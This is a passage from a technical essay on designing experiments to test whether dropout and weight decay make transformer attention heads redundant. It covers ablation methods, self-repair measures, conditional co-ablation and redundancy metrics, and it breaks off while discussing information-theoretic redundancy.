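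Both losses must come from models with their masks switched off, because the training loss includes the masks and exaggerates the gap. In the linear model with four units and p = 0.1, the error is 0.027 with masks and 0.0007 without them. The earlier checkpoint is also a problem because the learning rate has not finished decaying and the weights are still noisy. A separate, shorter run with its own complete schedule fixes this but still has fewer updates.

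Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models of different sizes at the same loss on three synthetic datasets. Simple classifiers trained on the larger models' representations did 2.0% to 6.9% better. Even within one architecture, the training algorithm and the number of steps affected downstream performance at equal loss. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide 64-layer model had a much lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer model after 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

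*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a much closer relationship between loss and task performance, with most results for LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters falling on the same curve. Loss is probably a good guide to ability among models trained in similar ways. But changing the regulariser changes the training algorithm, and *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that this is one of the cases where loss is not enough to predict ability.

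Accuracy is closer to the behaviour the researcher plans to ablate, but it is a coarse measure. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the indirect-object sentences, and a model with a much smaller average logit difference could score nearly as well. Models with equal accuracy can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models of the same size that differed only in seed. The models' accuracies were usually similar, but their agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

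Matching the models on the metric the ablation will change, such as the average logit difference, measured before ablation, is better. The researcher should choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts and run the ablations on another. Otherwise, a checkpoint that did well by luck on the first set would look stronger than it is.

The main comparison should be between models trained for the same number of steps, because it is the only one that doesn't select models by how training turned out. Comparing models at equal loss is a useful second test. If dropout lowers ablation sensitivity in both comparisons, the effect is unlikely to come from the dropout models being weaker. If the effect appears only at equal steps, it probably comes more from slower learning than from redundancy. The second comparison takes little extra work if the runs save regular checkpoints, as the Pythia runs did every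 1,000 steps.

### Why heads do not correspond across seeds

Head 6.1 in one model need not have the same function as head 6.1 in the other arm, so comparing the damage from ablating each can mislead. The heads in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two heads, together with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so twelve heads can be arranged in about 479 million equivalent orders. Which head gets which number depends arbitrarily on the initial weights.

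Renumbering would be manageable if every head had a clear counterpart in the other models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained GPT-like models with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller designs and 5 for each design the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention weights on a fixed set of prompts. They defined the head's stability as its cosine similarity to this best match, averaged over the other seeds. In one 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5.

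The 0.70 figure probably overstates how well the heads correspond. Any two heads are somewhat similar because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. The method also lets several heads share the same best match. Bali and colleagues found that ablating the less stable heads in the later layers tended to have a larger effect, although the correlations were small and noisy. The heads that matter most in an ablation study may therefore be the hardest to match.

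Matching heads is especially risky in an experiment on weight decay. Bali and colleagues found that AdamW, which adds weight decay, gave clearly more stable heads than Adam in 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Heads would then match better in the arm with weight decay, and the worse matches in the other arm could be mistaken for a difference in ablation sensitivity. The effect may not extend to other kinds of similarity, since Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay made image networks more likely to diverge after a small change.

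One remedy is to compare how ablation damage is distributed across components. The researcher ablates every head in every model, then compares the arms on the average damage, the largest damage from any single head, and the share of heads whose removal does almost nothing. These measures don't require head 6.1 to have the same role in two models. The average alone is not enough, because in the linear model it hardly changes when dropout spreads the signal.

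Distributions can't show whether dropout gave a particular head a backup. For that, the same head has to exist in both arms.

### Branching both arms from one checkpoint

The other remedy is to train one model up to step k, copy it, and continue training one copy with dropout and the other without, on the same batches. Head 6.1 then starts out identical in both copies.

Whether the two copies stay comparable depends on k, the training step at which they are made. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) copied image networks at various points in training and trained the copies with different data orders. They then blended the two sets of final weights in different proportions and measured each blend's error. When they made the copies at the start of training, some blends were no better than random guessing in all but the smallest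 network. The extra error from blending essentially disappeared when they copied ResNet-20, a small network, after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%.

Kwok and colleagues found that much of the sensitivity to small changes disappeared within the first 0.5% of training. When they made a change early enough to separate two networks, reordering the units to align them did not reduce the loss of blends of the two networks. Early divergence therefore seems to involve more than a reordering of the same units.

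These results come mainly from image networks, and the copies differed only in their data order or in one small change. But dropout keeps disturbing one copy until training ends. A researcher should therefore check whether the heads still correspond in the finished models, for instance by testing whether head 6.1 in one copy is more similar to head 6.1 in the other than to any other head in that layer.

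Branching later makes heads more likely to correspond across the models, but it tests a narrower hypothesis. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which name mover heads and several other circuits emerged in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000, out of 143,000. At 3% of training, or step 4,290, many of these heads may already exist. Branching then could show whether dropout adds backups to existing heads, but it would miss any influence on how the heads first form. Branching at both step 500 and step 10,000 would test for both effects, though the heads would be more likely to stop corresponding after the earlier branch.

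Researchers can also switch dropout off at the branch. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* defines early dropout, which stops at a chosen step, and late dropout, which starts at one. Comparing these two arms with constant dropout and no dropout can show whether dropout matters while the heads form, later on, or throughout. If early dropout lowered sensitivity to ablation at first but the difference disappeared by the end of training, the redundancy would depend on continued dropout.

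All branches from one checkpoint inherit its quirks, so the experiment needs several checkpoints from independent runs. It also needs an extra copy that continues training without dropout but sees the data in a different order. Comparing this copy with the original dropout-free copy shows how far two copies diverge under the same regulariser.

### Weight decay also changes the learning rate

Unlike changing the dropout rate, raising the weight decay λ also raises the effective learning rate. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, so a learning step of a given size changes them proportionally more. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites experiments in which the higher effective learning rate accounted for most of weight decay's regularising effect.

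The size of the effect is easy to work out for weights whose overall scale does not affect the network's output. Each learning step u is then at right angles to the weight vector w, so it makes w longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two balance when

‖u‖² ≈ 2ηλ · ‖w‖², which gives ‖u‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) gives this square root as the effective learning rate. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, each step changes the weights by about 1.1% of their length. Lowering λ to 0.01 reduces this to 0.35%. With AdamW, whose steps have a roughly constant size, lowering λ to 0.01 also makes the weights about 3.2 times as long.

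The balance takes time to develop. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) derives that the squared length approaches it exponentially when the learning rate is constant. For these values, closing about 63% of the remaining gap takes 8,300 steps at λ = 0.1 and 83,000 steps at λ = 0.01. In a run of 20,000 steps, the λ = 0.1 arm would come close to its balance, while the λ = 0.01 arm would still be far from it.

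Adjusting the learning rate cannot remove both differences. With AdamW, raising η tenfold while cutting λ tenfold restores the effective learning rate but makes the balanced weights ten times as long. The researcher can learn more by training models at all four combinations of two λ values and two η values, with each pair a factor of ten apart. Two of these combinations have the same ηλ, so the researcher can see whether ablation sensitivity follows λ or the effective learning rate.

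The formula is only a rough guide for transformers, because the scale of many of their weights affects the output. For example, enlarging a head's query matrix sharpens its attention, which could change how much the model depends on that head. An experiment on weight decay should therefore report each arm's weight norms as well as its loss.

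## Ablating both arms fairly and measuring compensation

Suppose a researcher trains one arm with dropout on its MLP units at p = 0.1 and a matched arm without dropout, then sets the same share of units to zero in both. If the dropout arm loses less accuracy, the cause could be redundancy, or it could be that only this arm trained with units at zero, about a tenth of them at a time. The comparison is unfair because zero ablation tests both how much information a network loses and how well its later layers handle an unusual input.

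*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares two image networks, one of which was trained with half the channels in a particular layer dropped at each step. Ablating single units in that layer did far less damage to the dropout network. The paper concludes that dropout spreads information across units, which is plausible. But losing one unit is also a much milder disturbance than losing half the channels, so the dropout network's exposure to larger disturbances during training may also explain the result.

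### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the output gave later layers about the current input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that no training input produced. Redundancy protects a network against deletion, and exposure to zeros during training protects it against spoofing when the replacement value is zero.

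Li and Janson's optimal ablation is meant to get as close as possible to pure deletion. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from zeros, means or randomly resampled values must be spoofing. For the median component on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Almost 90% of the damage from zeroing a typical head or MLP block was therefore spoofing. Training with zeros could in principle remove most of that damage without making the network any more redundant.

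OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 small with dropout, yet Li and Janson's zero ablations still caused a great deal of spoofing. This is not very surprising, because they ablated whole heads and MLP blocks, which GPT-2's dropout never removed. Familiarity with zeros probably helps mainly when ablation removes the same kind of component as the dropout masks. It should therefore bias head-ablation results most in the positive-control arm, which drops whole heads, and much less in an arm with GPT-2's dropout.

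Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a related argument about removing words from a model's input. They imagine a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words, then tested with the word replaced by a mask symbol. No training example contains the symbol, so the data do not determine the model's answer to it, which depends largely on things like the random seed and the hyperparameters. The same could be true of zeroed units in the arm without dropout. If so, that arm's sensitivity to zero ablation should vary more from seed to seed, which is easy to check.

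Hase and colleagues' remedy was to train on inputs with most of the words removed, alongside the ordinary inputs. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. A dropout experiment can't use this remedy, because training both arms with missing units would give both the treatment. But it can use another part of their design, which was to test ordinary and specially trained models under several ways of removing words.

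### Crossing the training arm with the ablation

The researcher should ablate the same kinds of component in both arms with zeros, with means and with resampled values. Neither arm trained with means or resampled values in place of a unit's output. If dropout made the network redundant, the dropout arm should lose less under all three. If dropout only accustomed the network to zeros, its advantage should appear mainly under zero ablation. Here is an invented example:

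| Average fall in logit difference | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| With dropout | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| With dropout, as a share of without | 33% | 75% | 75% |

Dropout reduces the damage by two thirds under zero ablation but only by a quarter under the other two methods. The quarter is the better estimate of what redundancy contributes, and zero ablation alone would have given an estimate more than twice as large.

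Comparing the shares is safer than comparing the raw differences. Suppose dropout had halved the damage in every column. The raw differences would then be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, and dropout would seem to help most under zero ablation, but only because zeros do more damage to begin with. Shares become unstable when the damage is close to zero, so the table should also report the falls.

The crossed design also fails if the components' average outputs are close to zero, because mean ablation is then nearly the same as zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks, using both zeros and means. In five of the seven model families, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were tiny and the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often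 well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A researcher should therefore check the average activations in each arm before treating mean ablation as a separate test.

Zero is not always the most damaging value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means in small image networks. Perhaps this is because zero is a common value for units in such networks and indicates to later layers that a feature is absent.

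Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual activations, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, but their effect depends on the reference inputs. Both arms should therefore use the same reference inputs, with each model supplying its own activations. Many ablation studies already repeat their main result with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, did so with means because zero is arbitrary. The crossed design also tests whether the gap between the arms changes with the replacement.

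Even resampling is not perfectly neutral, because dropout disturbs the inputs of later layers throughout training and may make them more tolerant of disturbances in general. Adding optimal ablation as a fourth column should remove more of this bias, provided the researcher fits the constant on one set of prompts and measures the damage on another. An arm trained with Gaussian noise needs a different extra column, because noise is the disturbance it was trained with.

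### Rescaling and going past the trained rate

Ablation normally leaves out dropout's rescaling of the surviving units, and this omission matters when many units are missing. In the linear model with four units and p = 0.1, each unit contributes 0.243, so removing one leaves an output of 0.73. Multiplying the surviving units by the training-time factor of 1/0.9 would raise the output to 0.81. A factor of 4/3 would restore the full 0.97 and make the ablation appear harmless.

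The main comparison should therefore leave the surviving units unscaled in both arms. Rescaling is more reasonable when a researcher removes a large random fraction q of the units, since later layers would otherwise receive inputs that are too small as well as incomplete. The researcher must then multiply the surviving units' outputs by 1/(1 − q) in both arms. *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) gives a simple procedure that applies dropout repeatedly, each time to the units that survived the previous round. At p = 0.1, three successive rounds leave about 90%, 81% and 73% of the units, scaled up by 1.11, 1.23 and 1.37.

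Another way to separate redundancy from familiarity is to remove more units than dropout removed during training. In a layer of 100 units with p = 0.1, dropout usually removes about 10 at a time, and it removes 20 or more only about once in 500 draws. Removing 40 is therefore new to both arms. If the dropout arm keeps its advantage at 40, familiarity with that many zeros cannot be the reason. If the advantage disappears soon after 10, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have adapted only to small numbers of zeros, or it may have real redundancy but only enough to cover losses of the size that occurred in training.

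### Self-repair as a difference between two changes

A fair ablation still does not reveal whether a network lost little because it had spare copies or because later components responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the response with

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. After resample ablation, its direct effect is usually close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

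This measure leaves out static redundancy, as it should, and is zero for the four parallel units of the linear model.

However, the formula combines compensation with damage to later components. If later heads depended on the ablated head, the logit may fall by 0.7, making self-repair −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as repair. But compensation and breakage can happen in the same run, and the formula gives only the net result. If dropout makes later layers depend less on any one earlier head, breakage will shrink and measured self-repair will rise, even if compensation does not increase.

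Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and averaged over the top 2%, or 20,000 of the million tokens they used for models such as Pythia and GPT-2 small. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average and very noisy. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

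The filter makes the arms hard to compare because it selects different tokens in every model. Also, if dropout spreads a signal over more heads, each head's largest direct effects will be smaller, so ablation will leave a smaller drop in logits to repair. Using the same task prompts for every head in both arms avoids the token mismatch. Dividing by the direct effect adjusts for the difference in size, but the division needs care.

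### Heads, MLPs and LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into three parts:

self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLPs' direct effects + LayerNorm

The LayerNorm part comes from the final normalisation step, whose scale S is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to S′. If no later head or MLP responds, the change in the logit is

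Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31, and the self-repair is 0.19. The 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

How often this happens depends on the ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. A regulariser that changes the length of the residual stream, or a typical head's share of it, could therefore change self-repair without creating any backup. The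 researcher should run each ablation once normally and once with the scale held at its value in the intact model.

On average, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. The paper sometimes describes this as 30% of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda rightly treat the number as only a rough indication, because the raw shares took extreme values and they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging.

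Limiting the shares biases their average. If noise makes the share +300% on half the tokens and −300% on the other half, the true average is zero but the limited average is 50%. Leaving them unlimited is no better. If one token has a direct effect of 0.50 and a repair of 0.30, and another has 0.01 and 0.10, their shares are 60% and 1,000%, and the average of 530% describes neither. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect gives 0.40/0.51, or 78%. This ratio is much more stable, provided the total direct effect is well above zero.

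Much of the MLP repair comes from neurons that normally lower the correct logit and lower it less after the ablation, as the MLP layers did in McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla-like model. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Dropout is suspected of encouraging components to take over a lost function, so a researcher should record separately how much of the MLP repair comes from components that helped in the intact model and how much from components that opposed the answer.

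Tracking individual neurons is unlikely to work. Rushing and Nanda selected the tokens on which Pythia-160M compensated most for the ablation of one head, and no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to that compensation on more than 16% of them.

### Finding dormant backups by removing two things

Self-repair gives a total but does not identify a backup component that was silent before the ablation. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation for this. The researcher supplies a primary set of heads, such as the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, and scores every other head u by

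score(u) = E(effect of removing u after the primary set) − E(effect of removing u alone)

E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup head scores high.

They also proved that scores computed for each component in the intact model can miss a backup completely. In their construction, a logit receives q + (1 − q) · b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed. When q = 1, b has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero, so the backup looks identical to a head with the same activation and no connection to the output. When q = 0, the logit receives b.

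On the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. The best intact-model attribution method, which estimates importance from gradients, reached 0.665. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so subtracting each head's original importance raised the AUC substantially. Conditional co-ablation also performed well with the other replacement values, reaching 0.974 with means and 0.961 with resampling. Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed raised its AUC to 0.983.

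Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method's top eight contained four of them. Backups are also easier to identify in intact models than 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers reached 0.93 without any ablation. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores computed from one component at a time.

Conditional co-ablation separates the two kinds of network that dropout favoured in the linear model. With four parallel units, removing a second unit raises the loss by 0.243 whether or not the first is present, so the score is zero. With a first unit and a later backup, removing the backup raises the loss by 0.09 in the intact network and by 0.90 after the first unit is removed. In a real transformer, normalisation can also raise the score of a head that has not responded, such as either of the two backups in layer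 9.

To use the method on newly trained models, a researcher needs to find the primary set in each one. Gong and colleagues provide a usable rule, which is to select heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and copy what they attend to, then take the three with the largest direct effects. In GPT-2 small, this recovered exactly the three known name movers without removing anything.

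They also removed the name movers gradually, scaling their outputs down in steps of a quarter. The average damage from then ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases suggest that the backups respond in proportion to the missing signal, since switching on at a threshold would produce a jump.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built a theory around such proportional responses. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

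Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. The dose λ places any replacement value v on a line between them:

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The intact value has a dose of +1, the partner's value has −1, and the midpoint, which does not distinguish true from false, has 0. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later neuron or other direction contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted

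E = own + γ · λ

The slope γ describes how the later direction responds to the core. If γ is negative, the direction is a "counterweight", whose contribution rises as the core's signal is removed. If γ is positive, the direction is a "relay", which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so the line puts its contribution at −2.95 logits in the intact model and −1.79 at dose 0. An ablation study would record the difference as 1.16 logits of self-repair, although the neuron still pushes against the right answer, just less strongly.

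Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. These slopes show that the directions respond to the core, but don't by themselves establish that the response is linear. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three doses predicted them better, so a line is a good approximation but not exact. Beyond a dose of −1, the response flattens out.

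From this, Ahmad and colleagues argue that the counterweights oppose the core all the time, and that ablation only reveals this opposition as self-repair. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten later heads in the indirect-object circuit followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, one of the heads that normally suppress the correct name, had by far the largest slope.

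The theory explains a good deal, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. They selected the 81 directions for output weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that the theory does not rule out a component that does not respond to the core in the intact model and becomes active only when the core is removed.

Dropout could still be the cause of compensation even if compensation is a standing response. The backup in the two-unit linear model is an example. If the first unit outputs 0.9 · λ, the second contributes 0.9 − 0.81 · λ, a straight line with a slope of −0.81, and dropout made that slope worth learning. The theory describes how compensation works in a finished model, while the dropout hypothesis is about why training produced it. An experiment can therefore test whether dropout makes slopes more negative.

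The same ablation can also give the two arms different doses. Suppose the core neuron outputs 3 and 1 on a pair of statements in one arm, and 1 and −1 in the other. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 in the first arm and 0 in the second. With a slope of −0.5 in both arms, and if the line held that far, the counterweight's contribution would rise by 1.5 in the first arm and 0.5 in the second. The measured compensation would differ threefold even though the counterweights were equally strong. Mean ablation gives doses closer to 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs. Setting the neuron to each pair's own midpoint gives every pair in both arms a dose of exactly 0.

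### Why 4.5% and 30% do not conflict

Ahmad and colleagues also estimated that normalisation accounted for no more than 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's 30% measures something different, so the two figures need not conflict.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | around 30%, an average | 4.5%, a maximum |
| Share of what | the ablated head's direct effect | the change in one later neuron's contribution |
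| Intervention | resample ablation of a head | moving core neurons towards or past the partner's value |
| Effect on the stream | usually shortens it | can shorten or lengthen it |

The 30% includes the rescaling of everything in the residual stream, which can be large compared with a single head, while the 4.5% includes only the rescaling of one neuron's own contribution. The 4.5% maximum came from a Qwen neuron that contributed −2.86 in the intact model and whose contribution rose by 6.94 after an extreme dose. Normalisation shrank all contributions by 11%, which accounts for 0.11 × 2.86, or about 0.31, of the 6.94.

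Ahmad and colleagues state that their check does not apply to ablations that delete a component. An experiment that removes heads therefore still has to control for LayerNorm, despite the 4.5% figure.

### Which measures carry over to another model

A measure can be compared across separately trained models only if it does not depend on how the heads are numbered, on the overall size of the logits, or on how strong the same ablation is in each model. None of the measures meets all three conditions as published, but most come close with small changes.

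| Measure | Form to compare between arms | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | total repair divided by total direct effect, over all heads and the same tokens | compensation and breakage partly cancel |
| LayerNorm's part | the same ratio with the scale free and with it fixed | depends on the type of ablation |
| Conditional co-ablation | growth in a head's effect on the logit difference, divided by the intact logit difference | each model needs its own primary set |
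| Dose slope | distribution of slopes, each divided by the intact score | each model needs its own core |

The size of the logits matters because dropout and weight decay can both change how confident a model is. If all the logits in one model are 20% larger, its self-repair measured in logits is also 20% larger, but the ratio of totals stays the same.

Gong and colleagues' score is harder to transfer. It squares the effects, so the same 20% becomes 44%, and it weights them by each model's probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a given change in their logit difference counts almost three times as much at 50% confidence as at 90%. A less confident dropout model could therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to backups. The score works well for ranking heads within one model, but the logit difference is better for comparing models. The AUC of 0.941 has no counterpart in newly trained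 models, because they have no documented backups to check the ranking against.

The slope's dose adjusts to each model's own activations, which is an advantage, but selection can bias the comparison. If a researcher searches harder for counterweights in one arm, or the search rule happens to suit that arm, the slopes there will look larger. Researchers should therefore use the same rule to choose the core and the later components in every model, and they should include the components with slopes near zero in the comparison.

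This is much easier with copies branched from one checkpoint. If their heads and neurons still correspond at the end of training, the researcher can measure the slope of the same neuron in both copies, or test whether the same head became a backup only in the copy trained with dropout. For models trained separately from the start, the best main measure is probably the ratio of total repair to total direct effect, computed with resample ablation and a fixed LayerNorm scale. It doesn't require knowing a circuit or matching heads between models.

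## Choosing a redundancy metric

The ratio of repair to direct effect measures compensation but not static redundancy, so a dropout experiment needs a second metric. Researchers use several, and the results seem to conflict because dropout clearly increases redundancy by some metrics and barely changes it by others. Three very small networks show how this can happen.

### Three networks with four units

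In each network, the outputs of four units add up to a signal of size 1.

- In network A, one unit produces the whole signal and the other three produce nothing.
- In network B, each unit produces a quarter of the signal.
- In network C, one unit produces the whole signal. A backup in a later layer outputs nothing while that unit is present, and supplies the full signal when it is missing. The other two units are idle.

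| | A: one unit | B: even split | C: dormant backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall from removing one unit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Largest fall from removing one unit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Largest fall from removing two units | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of those two units' separate falls | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected signal after 1, 2 and 3 random removals | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 1, 0.83, 0.50 |
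| Signal when only one unit is kept | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

As in the linear model, A and B have the same average fall. They also have the same expected signal after any number of random removals. They differ in their largest fall and in the spread of results. After two removals, B always has a signal of 0.5, while A has either 1 or 0.

Recording accuracy instead of the signal would also separate A from B. If any remaining signal is enough to produce the right answer, B answers correctly until its last unit is removed, while A loses its signal half the time after two removals.

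Ablating any single unit in network C has no effect, so every unit looks unimportant. Only removing the active unit and its backup together reveals the redundancy, because that eliminates the full signal. Conditional co-ablation tests for this kind of gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Random removals also reveal the backup here, because one pair in six contains both units. But GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so a random pair would almost never be the right one.

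The gap can appear even if the backup was never dormant. Suppose two units both output the full signal all the time and the read-out caps their sum at 1. This network matches C in every row of the table, although neither unit responds to the loss of the other. To distinguish this network from C, a researcher has to measure the second unit's direct effect before and after removing the first, as in the self-repair formula.

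### Random subsets and retrained probes

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how many randomly chosen units of a layer are enough for a task. (Vedant Nanda is not the Nanda of Rushing and Nanda.) They recorded the last hidden layer of an image network, kept a random subset of its n units, and trained a linear probe on that subset. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. If f is the smallest number of units with which such probes reach, on average, a share δ of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer, then

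diffused redundancy = 1 − f/n

In a ResNet50, this layer has 2,048 units. At δ = 0.9, its diffused redundancy was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so about 205 random units were enough. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, it was only 0.20. The layer's redundancy therefore depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the layer's width. In a version of the network with only 8 units in this layer, the probe needed nearly all of them.

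Nanda and colleagues also trained ResNet50s with dropout on this layer, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected dropout to increase diffused redundancy but found almost no effect. The metric can detect the effects of training, since diffused redundancy was much higher in a network trained on images altered to fool it.

The linear model may explain this. Suppose four units carry the same signal and the network's read-out uses only one of them. Dropout would spread the read-out weight evenly across the four, so the largest fall in output from ablating one unit would shrink from 1 to about 0.25. But the probe doesn't use the network's own read-out, and it can recover the full signal from any one of the four units both before and after the change. Diffused redundancy would therefore stay the same even though worst-case ablation sensitivity fell.

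The metric also misses dormant backups, because the probe is trained on activations from the intact network, where C's backup outputs nothing. C therefore scores the same as A.

### Copies that cannot replace each other

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, kept each network's own read-out. They trained image networks at widths from a quarter to four times the normal size and measured two quantities:

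- Prunability is the share of units that a researcher can remove at random before 20% of the network's answers change.
- Redundancy is the number of units in a layer beyond the number of principal components (independent directions of variation) that explain 95% of the variance in its activity.

They showed by construction that either can occur without the other. Start with a layer whose output weights are θ, and double its width without changing what the network computes:

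| Units added | Output weights | More prunable? | More redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies | θ on the originals, 0 on the copies | yes | yes |
| unrelated units | θ on the originals, 0 on the new units | yes | no |
| copies | (θ + b)/2 on the originals, (θ − b)/2 on the copies, with b large | no | yes |

For the last row, if a unit outputs 1, with θ = 1 and b = 10, the weights on the unit and its copy are 5.5 and −4.5, and together they still give 1. Removing the original leaves −4.5, and removing the copy leaves 5.5. So a layer full of perfect copies can be extremely sensitive to ablation.

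Dropout should strongly discourage large weights of opposite sign. At p = 0.1, the linear model's dropout penalty is 5.6 for weights of 5.5 and −4.5, but 0.056 for two weights of 0.5. Dropout could therefore make a layer much less sensitive to ablation without changing its principal components.

In nearly all of Casper and colleagues' experiments, the number of prunable units, redundant units or both more than doubled when the width doubled. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on these trends in AlexNet, an older image network. That comparison mainly tested growth with width, so it is weak evidence about how much dropout changes redundancy at a fixed width. The size of the initial weights mattered more. Changing it gave the networks more units of one kind and fewer of the other, so measuring only prunability or only redundancy could have led to the wrong conclusion.

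Prunability has two further problems in a dropout experiment. It measures tolerance of random removals, which dropout trains, so the dropout arm has an advantage even without extra copies. It also counts unchanged answers instead of correct ones, so a network that gives the same answer to every input scores perfectly.

### Information shared by pairs of units

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy with information theory. Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations of two units, and let Y be the state of the next layer. The mutual information I, which is how much knowing the units reduces uncertainty about Y, splits into four parts:

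I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either unit provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each unit, and S is synergy, which is available only from both units together. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, XOR is pure synergy, because neither input alone helps predict the output.

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units to compute XOR or to copy one of two inputs. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Redundancy, averaged over pairs of units, rose with dropout on both tasks.

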